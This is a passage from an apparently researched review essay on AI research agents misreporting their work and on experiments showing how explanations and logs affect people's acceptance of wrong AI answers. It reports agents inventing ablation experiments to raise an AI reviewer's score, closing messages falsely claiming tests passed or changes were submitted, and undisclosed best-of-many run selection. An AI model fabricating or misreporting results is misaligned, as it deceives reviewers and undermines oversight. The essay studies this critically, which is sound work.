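The matching entries themselves are better evidence. The baseline's fidelity looks like a mix-up, since it measures the same quantity in a closely related run. Another paper reports that a method needs 1.57 times as many of a certain quantum operation, but the only match is a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which looks like a coincidence. The researchers found only a few matches to unrelated lines like this, so misattribution is probably more common than invention, but invented numbers may make up more than a fifth of the total.

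According to *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, over 99% of agents' citations lead to a real source, but about 16% lead to the wrong paper.

Agents sometimes invent results. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe an agent they built to improve published machine learning methods and write up the results. An AI reviewer sometimes complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The agent often made some up in response, and the draft's review score rose.

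Telling the agent not to invent results was not enough. Giving it clearer records of the real experiments helped more, but its papers still described experiments it had never run. These tended to appear in the supporting analyses, where Miyai and colleagues think even human reviewers might miss them. The agent used models from 2025, but newer agents still claim work they did not do, as the 68 submissions in the benchmark show.

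### Tracing a number to its source

Finding a value somewhere in the files proves little, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for the right source for each value. It uses no AI model, so anyone who runs it on the same files gets the same result.

The program first collects the words around each number in the paper and finds every value in the result files that rounds to that number. It ignores the agent's own prose. It then scores how well the label and file path of each matching value fit the words in the paper:

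*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Here *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper, and *E* is the set of words attached to the value in the files. The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The denominator penalizes long, general labels that would overlap with almost anything.

Suppose the passage around a reported 0.9992 contains 15 different words, including "proposed", "method" and "fidelity". If a value has a four-word label that includes all three of those words, it scores 3/(√16 × √15), or 0.19. A value from the baseline run, also with a four-word label, shares only "fidelity" with the passage and scores 1/(√18 × √15), or 0.06. The program requires a score of at least 0.12, so it would accept the first value and reject the second.

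To guard against coincidence, the program also repeats the search with ten false numbers close to the reported one, such as 0.9990 and 0.9994. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than all ten.

The program certified 85 of the 211 hand-labeled results, and the annotators had judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92%. However, it would certify only about 23% of all results in the papers. Most uncertified numbers turned out to be traceable too (19 of 31 in the final test sample), so a failure to certify a number is weak evidence that it is untraceable. Certification also does not show whether the experiment was sound. For example, every number in the kernel paper could be traceable despite the four missing experiments.

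For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same passages and candidate sources that the annotators had seen. It recognized 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, so an AI reviewer can accept a number from the wrong run even when it has the relevant evidence. The program accepted seven of the 53 unsupported numbers. The two methods work better together. On the claims that the researchers had not used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

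The researchers then ran the program on 99 of the benchmark's submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. The GPT-6 Astra figure covers just four papers. Because the program misses many traceable numbers, these percentages are minimums.

Claude Opus 5.5's papers met about 90% of the judge's integrity criteria, yet the program certified only 14% of their numbers. The researchers hypothesize that this is because the judge checks only two or three questions about numbers per paper and concentrates on the main results. Opus 5.5 may report those correctly but calculate many lesser figures as it writes, without saving them anywhere. If they are right, a reviewer who finds a report's main results correct will learn less about its other numbers than one might expect.

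### What a closing message leaves out

An agent's closing message is much shorter than a paper, so it has to leave out much more. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the last message of each session with the software's automatic log of the agent's actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The logs contain 355,942 actions. On average, the message referred to 9.4% of a session's actions.

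They also gave an AI model only the message and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. They compared this list with the log using an F1 score, which is twice the number of matching items divided by the total number of items in both lists. The average F1 score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

Any good summary leaves out most actions, since few developers want to read about every file that an agent opened. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message made four claims about them. Because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, four claims could cover at most 4/59 of the log, or 7%. A list of four correct actions and no incorrect ones would score only 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13. Both measures are therefore low mostly because the messages are short, which the researchers accept is inevitable. They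 also counted only the last message, although an average session contained about seven written responses, so a developer may already have read about the earlier work.

An omission matters more when the missing information would have changed the reader's mind. For example, if a missing file kept an agent from finishing part of a task, a reader who doesn't know this may think the task is complete. The study did not measure how often messages left out information of this kind. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a very incomplete message is only a weak sign that the developer will do so.

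Some of the messages were inaccurate, which is a worse fault than brevity. In one, the agent wrote "All tests pass", although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, the agent wrote that it had submitted a proposed code change, but the log shows no such action.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common such claims are, but this part of the study failed validation. They used an AI model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simpler rules could not match. In a check of 99 of these judgments, the model had labeled 67% of the claims as supported, while a human coder labeled only 36% as supported. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims were unsupported. The failure does not undermine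 the finding about omissions in the same way, because a lenient model would make the messages look more complete than they were.

The researchers also asked whether an agent's message resembles its plan more than its actions. They converted the plan, the log and the message into sequences of broad action types. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It reads and edits the file but never runs the test, then writes that it did all three. The plan contains all three of the message's steps in order, while the log contains two. The index is the plan's share of the message's steps minus the log's share, 3/3 − 2/3, or 0.33. A positive value means the message is closer to the plan, and a negative value means it is closer to the log.

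The median index was zero, so messages did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). The kernel agent's closing message, in which it claimed that no experiments were outstanding, illustrates this pattern.

But part of this correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any part of the message that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. Some of the correlation could therefore appear even if the plan didn't influence the message. The study shows that many messages resemble a plan that the agent abandoned, but the correlation probably overstates how strongly plans shape messages.

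### Correct numbers and overstated conclusions

An agent can also mislead readers when every number it reports is correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical rounds of training and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all. When the evaluators removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

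Choosing the best of many runs can create an apparent improvement by chance alone. Suppose an agent trains 20 equally good models whose scores vary randomly around a mean of 80%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 20 will score about 81.9% on average. A reviewer who traces this figure to the files will find it under the right method and metric, and won't see the problem without knowing about the other 19 runs.

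Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report more favorable evidence about agents' honesty in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version. Kirgis and colleagues also examined the agents' recorded output and code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents began with ambitious claims and gave them up when the results were negative.

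Each main agent could delegate work to subagents, which misreported results five times. The main agents had instructions to double-check this work and caught all five errors, so none reached the final papers.

Yet the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark's judge, however, could fail a paper for any mismatch with the record, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made the conclusions more attractive. A number from the wrong run that didn't affect the argument could easily count as a failure in the benchmark and go unnoticed in the case studies. Two projects are also too few to establish how often an agent misreports its work, and the instruction to double-check may have made the reports more accurate.

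Two human reviewers each rejected a paper written by an AI agent. One agent had looked for signals inside a model that would show when new data differ from the data the model was built for. After a few candidates failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found it so hedged that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done. The agents had added many of these caveats in response to criticism from AI reviewers, instead of redesigning the experiments. Cautious wording can therefore make a report more accurate while making the work harder for a reviewer to judge.

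Language models also overstate conclusions when they summarize other people's research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated broader conclusions than those in the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. Three of the models did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

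In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for models' summaries as for people's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 20% of the people's summaries contained a broad generalization, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

According to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025), one summary endorsed a diabetes drug as an effective and safe treatment when the original finding was that it was "better than placebo". The models were about twice as likely to produce generalized conclusions when told to stay faithful to the source and avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. The newer models in the study generally did worse than the older ones, although Anthropic's Claude models were the most faithful.

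All of these models are now old, and they were summarizing other people's finished papers, so the results don't show how often a current agent overstates its own findings. They do suggest that a reviewer should compare an agent's conclusions with the results it reports, even when all those results are accurate.

Readers can sometimes make this comparison without opening any files. Nguyen could see that the agent's conclusion was too broad because the paper disclosed how few signals the agent had tried. But Nguyen had spent months working on the same question, and few reviewers know a subject that well.

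## Experiments on explanations and the acceptance of wrong answers

A reviewer who knows the subject less well than Nguyen has to rely more on the agent's account of its work. Researchers have often tested whether such accounts make people accept wrong answers, though with much simpler material than research reports. Typically, participants answer questions with help from an AI that is sometimes wrong. Some see only the AI's answer, and others also see an explanation. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can calculate each group's correct and false acceptance rates.

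Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers in some experiments and fewer in others. Part of the difference seems to come from how easily people could check what they read.

### Reviews, law questions and mazes

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in several early experiments where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its judgments, but the AI by itself was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow this AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the explanations.

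Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, people judged whether a beer or book review was positive or negative, and the AI was right on 84% of the reviews. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the AI was right on 65%. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages in the reviews or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

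The explanations did not raise overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% of the time when they also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less.

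The high quality of the LSAT explanations may have been part of the problem. One of the researchers condensed them from a commercial study guide. The guide did not defend the wrong options, so the researchers wrote arguments for those in the same style. A participant whose AI had chosen a wrong option therefore read a competent case for it. In a sample of written comments, only 2% of the LSAT participants described using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

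Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking explanations like these takes about as much effort as answering the question without help. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. If so, explanations should reduce the acceptance of wrong answers only if they make checking much easier.

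They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes much like the one in Fok and Weld's example. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. In mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, the highlighting did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In mazes 50 squares wide, which are laborious to solve unaided, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path.

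In the second study, some participants got written directions such as "left, up, right, up" instead of a highlighted path, so they had to trace the same route through the maze one step at a time. They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. In a third study, the researchers colored the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. Offering 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

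The written directions are the closest of these to a research narrative. An agent's description of its method may contain everything a reviewer needs to find a mistake, but the reviewer still has to match each sentence to the code. Unlike a list of turns, though, a research report usually argues for something. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error, which agents don't do. For example, when an agent reports the baseline's fidelity as that of its new method, the number looks the same as a correct one.

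### Length and confidence

Reports are also much longer than bare results, and length can be persuasive by itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered an exam or trivia question correctly. One experiment varied the length of the model's explanation. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was of it.

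People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by the AUC, the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and their analysis favored the hypothesis of no difference. In the bell-curve model, these values correspond to a *d′* of about 0.14 and 0.25.

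Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, were a useful guide (AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78). When the wording of an explanation happened to match the model's internal probability, for example "I am not sure" when the probability was low, participants judged the answers more accurately. They did not answer more exam questions correctly themselves, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

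Honest expressions of doubt could be more useful in research review than they were in this experiment, because a reviewer can reject a result without supplying a better one. But the doubt has to match the real uncertainty. In Kirgis and colleagues' case studies, the caveats that agents added to their papers were often a response to criticism from AI reviewers, and they made one paper hard to judge. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

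People may also judge reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since someone who misses an error has more reason to agree with the answer.

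### Exam problems with half of the answers wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems each from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. DeepSeek R1, a language model, had answered four of the eight correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, on top of a fixed $3.

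The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's *reasoning trace*, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what commercial chatbots display. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation that another model wrote afterwards to argue for the answer. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

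Palod and colleagues report each group's accuracy, *A*, and its correct acceptance rate, *H*, which they call recall. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the correct acceptance rate and the share of wrong answers that participants rejected:

*A* = [*H* + (1 − *F*)] / 2

The false acceptance rate is therefore *F* = 1 + *H* − 2*A*. With the answer alone, *H* was 0.609 and *A* was 0.538, so *F* was 1 + 0.609 − 1.076, or 0.533. The table gives the results for all five groups. I calculated *d′* from *H* and *F*. The last column is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call *false trust*.

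| Shown with the answer | Correct acceptance rate, *H* | False acceptance rate, *F* | Discrimination, *d′* | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | 44% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 41% |

(Palod and colleagues also publish false acceptance rates directly. They differ from these by about one percentage point at most.)

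The one-sided explanation raised people's acceptance of wrong answers by about five points and of right answers by 14 points. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of wrong answers by two points and of right answers by 15. Both groups became more lenient, but they also seem to have become somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this contrast, because people who saw the reasoning trace were as accurate as people who saw the two-sided explanation (60.4%) and had a slightly higher *d′*. Two-sided explanations stand out because people who saw them accepted more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone.

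The researchers also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but by their own definition it was highest when participants saw only the answer. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, as long as they also accept enough additional right ones. A manager needs false trust to know how many approved results are flawed, while the false acceptance rate shows how many flaws get past the reviewer.

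None of these differences is certain, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Even if every judgment were independent, the standard error of a difference between two false acceptance rates would be about seven points, so both the five-point increase and the six-point decrease could easily be due to chance. The increases of 14 and 15 points in correct acceptance are about twice their standard errors. The differences in *d′* have a standard error of about 0.26 and are less certain than the increases in correct acceptance.

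Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. They called the reasoning trace helpful in 57% of cases, and in those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. Palod and colleagues infer that people get worse at detecting errors as explanations become more convincing. But participants gave these ratings after judging the answer, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to call its reasoning helpful.

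The effect of explanations also depended on how well participants knew the problem. Among those who said they could not solve it, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone, slightly worse than guessing, but 59% with the trace and 57% with the two-sided explanation. Those who said they knew the solution immediately were right 80% of the time with the answer alone and did worse with most kinds of explanation, but this comparison is based on very few judgments.

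### Making the explanation more persuasive

The one-sided explanation produced the highest false acceptance rate in Palod and colleagues' experiment, possibly because it was written to argue for an answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of explanations directly in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They gave 320 participants 20 cases each, with a short table of facts about a different person in each case. Half the participants predicted whether high school students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether adults earned more than a certain income. They also saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while three others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each case, participants learned whether they had been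 right.

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the persuasive style was slightly smaller and not significant. Reliance was lower still with the extreme style, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. Giving reasons at all seems to have mattered more than giving them forcefully, so a plainly written research report could have much the same effect as one that oversells its results.

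It may seem odd that people followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate themselves. In a task with two options, a change in the acceptance rates changes accuracy by

Δ*A* = *p* × Δ*H* − (1 − *p*) × Δ*F*

where *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right and Δ means "change in". If *p* is 0.7 and both acceptance rates rise by five points, accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5, or two points. For accuracy to stay the same, the false acceptance rate has to rise about 2.3 times as much as the correct acceptance rate. In an additional analysis, which they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. If the two rose about equally, accuracy should have improved slightly, and their experiment could have missed so small a gain.

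Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a different result when 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but also made their judgments more accurate overall. The formula predicts this for an AI that is usually right, even if people get no better at recognizing its mistakes.

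Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two assessments, one based on photographs of the car and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, participants followed the AI's overall advice more often. When the two disagreed, participants behaved as if they had not seen the assessments. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases, which meant that agreement did not make its advice more likely to be right. An agent's report that describes two analyses with the same result could similarly mislead a reviewer if both rest on the same faulty assumption, as in Bowkis and colleagues' example of the ten papers.

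These findings are consistent with a meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues, in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

### Explanations that helped law-test takers

One recent experiment found that explanations can help people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. One group of 20 students saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. Three other groups of 20 saw the answers with either ChatGPT-5's explanations, explanations written by experts, or the probability that ChatGPT-5 assigned to each option.

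| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did best by a wide margin and were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

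The middle column shows what Cohen and colleagues call *recovery*, rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one. A student can also reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong option, so the recovery rate doesn't determine the false acceptance rate. If ChatGPT-5's explanations raised recovery from 27.5% to 47.5%, the false acceptance rate could have been anything up to 72.5% without them and up to 52.5% with them. For example, both groups may have accepted half of the wrong answers, with the explanations mainly helping students choose correctly among the remaining options. The experiment therefore shows that explanations helped students solve the questions, but not necessarily that students accepted fewer wrong answers.

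The difference in recovery is also based on few judgments. Each group of students faced 80 wrong answers in total. The group with ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38, and the group without them corrected 22. This difference is fairly large, about 2.7 standard errors if the judgments are independent. However, Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying error, so it is unclear how strong the published evidence for recovery is.

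The same team found no such benefit for visual puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In a second experiment, students who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 38% for students who saw probabilities. This difference was not statistically significant, and the AI models and puzzles differed between the groups.

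### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that people could check some of the explanations but not others. Anyone can see whether a highlighted path crosses a wall. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a patient reader can check an argument against the text. The working of an exam problem can also be checked, but few of the high school graduates knew enough to find a mistake in it. Nothing in a student's age and study habits can prove that the student will pass, so GPT-4o's explanations gave people little to verify. Such an explanation can make people feel better informed without helping them judge whether the prediction is right.

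Bansal and colleagues' LSAT results are an exception, because people could have checked those explanations too. The content of the explanations may be the reason. Bansal's team wrote arguments for wrong options, and participants in the basic version saw an argument only for the AI's choice. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every option and showed students the unedited output, so students whose AI was wrong had probably also read about the right answer. They also reused Bansal's explanations for their expert condition, and students did considerably worse with these than with ChatGPT-5's.

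Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations also gave people a reason to doubt the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues had earlier tried something similar, explaining the AI's top two choices instead of only the first. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. They then built a version that added the second explanation only when the AI had low confidence. It reduced agreement with the AI in those cases but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Showing people the case for an alternative may help, but the evidence is limited. In a research report, an agent could do this by describing the most plausible way its conclusion might be wrong and naming the file that would show whether it is.

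An explanation saves little effort if the task is easy, and it doesn't help with checking if the task is so hard that the reader can't follow the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal's results arose because the reviews were too easy for explanations to be useful and the LSAT arguments were too complicated to check. This is plausible, but it is hard to refute unless someone measures the effort beforehand, because any failure of explanations to help can be attributed to the task being either too easy or too hard.

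To measure how much people value an explanation, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants how much of a 100-credit reward they would give up to have one. People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. Yet highlighting had not clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in medium mazes. People may value an explanation for saving them effort even when it doesn't make them more careful.

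If this account applies to research review, explanations can help most when repeating the work would be hard but checking a specific claim is easy, as when a report on a long experiment names the file that contains the result.

The AI's accuracy affects whether a given shift in acceptance does more good than harm. In Palod and colleagues' data, the one-sided explanation raised the correct acceptance rate by 14.1 percentage points and the false acceptance rate by 5.1. If these changes were the same at every level of AI accuracy, the explanation would increase the number of correct judgments whenever more than 27% of the AI's answers were right. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point rises to 64%. However, the changes would probably vary with accuracy, because people adjust to the AI they work with. Some of Bansal's participants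 stopped taking the AI's advice after a few bad experiences, while others began to follow it every time once it had corrected them.

Incentives probably explain less of the conflict. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that a larger bonus makes people more careful, but Bansal, Palod and Cohen all paid participants for correct answers and still got different results. Feedback may be more important for research review. Participants in Bansal's and Marusich's experiments learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could notice when the AI was misleading them. A reviewer who accepts a flawed result from an agent may not find out for months, if ever, and will read many more of its reports in the meantime.

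## Studies of people checking an agent's work through its own account

In the experiments on explanations, an AI answered a question and gave a reason. An agent leaves a longer account, covering many steps and written largely in its own words. Several 2026 studies gave people such an account and asked whether the agent's answer was right. Most of the tasks were everyday web searches, but checking them is more like reviewing research than judging a single explained answer is.

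*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three such studies from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser for tasks such as ordering food or comparing prices. It displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and a final answer, next to screenshots of the pages it visited. A careful user can therefore check the agent's own account of its actions against the screenshots.

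### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items.

This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the pizza task. Participants did much worse when they asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the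 price, and only two participants noticed.

Other participants noticed a problem but accepted the agent's work anyway. One said the agent was "not on the official website" but decided to trust it. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Accepting an incomplete result is reasonable when choosing an appetizer, but a research reviewer who did the same with missing experiments could approve a conclusion that the full set would have overturned.

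The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have caught more errors without the log. Participants were also supervising several running tasks at once, whereas a research reviewer usually starts after the agent has finished. The other two studies used finished runs.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants in the first study found the full log long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter summaries. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The *citation* summary was a short written justification of the answer, with phrases linked to screenshots. The *specification* was a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family wanted no guest passes.

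The researchers wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's account. If the agent claimed to have met a requirement when it hadn't, the checklist marked the requirement as met. Participants could still open the full log. Each participant judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each type of summary.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
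|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart seems to have made people more lenient than the citation summary did, because they did worse on wrong answers with the flowchart and better on right ones. If they accepted every wrong answer they misjudged, they told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with either aid (*d′* was about 1.1 with the flowchart and 1.0 with the citations). People did best on both kinds of answer with the specification, but they also took about a third longer.

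These comparisons are fragile. The percentages for wrong answers represent 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. More seriously, each type of summary had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one unusually difficult task could account for much of the difference. Participants could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks, so the false acceptance rates may be lower than the table suggests.

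### A reasonable process as a reason to accept

Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps "seem logical". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a summary of the process can encourage overreliance by hiding mistakes in how the agent carried out each step.

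Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest train ticket for a Friday. It opens the railway's website, searches the route, sorts the tickets by price and reports the first one. These steps are sensible, but the answer is wrong if the agent searched for Thursday. A reader who checks the list of steps will find nothing missing and may accept the answer. Readers can make the same mistake with a research paper's methods section, and could have made it with the plan for the quantum kernel experiments.

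The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others did not open every screenshot behind a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

However, a reason that someone writes down after a decision may not be what caused it. Five participants also cited a reasonable process when they trusted correct answers, and people in the third study likewise gave this reason both when they were right and when they were wrong. If a sound process makes a correct answer more likely, they were using real evidence but giving it too much weight.

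Looking at the agent's process also helped people find errors. One task required the agent to use a review by someone with a child, and a participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewer had one. A summary of the process can reveal a missing step like this, but it is much less likely to reveal a step the agent did badly.

This may be why participants disliked summaries that left the process out. One said that the specification's context was "very torn apart", and another found the citation summary hard to follow when it presented the steps in reverse order. Participants turned to the full log eight times when using the specification, four times when using the flowchart, and twice when using the citations.

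Yet they found the most errors with the specification, the format that most often made them go back to the log. The list of assumptions may have directed them to the errors, or feeling lost may have made them look harder, a possibility Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest for future research. In either case, a reader's complaint about missing context doesn't show that the reader is judging badly. It does show that the format takes extra time, which a reviewer with many reports to read may not be willing to spend.

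### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could browse the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

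The researchers report their results as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. For two separate sets of judgments, the formula is

*g* = [1 − 3/(4*m* − 1)] × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new and the ordinary interface, *s* is the standard deviation pooled across both sets, and *m* is the total number of judgments minus two. By convention, values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

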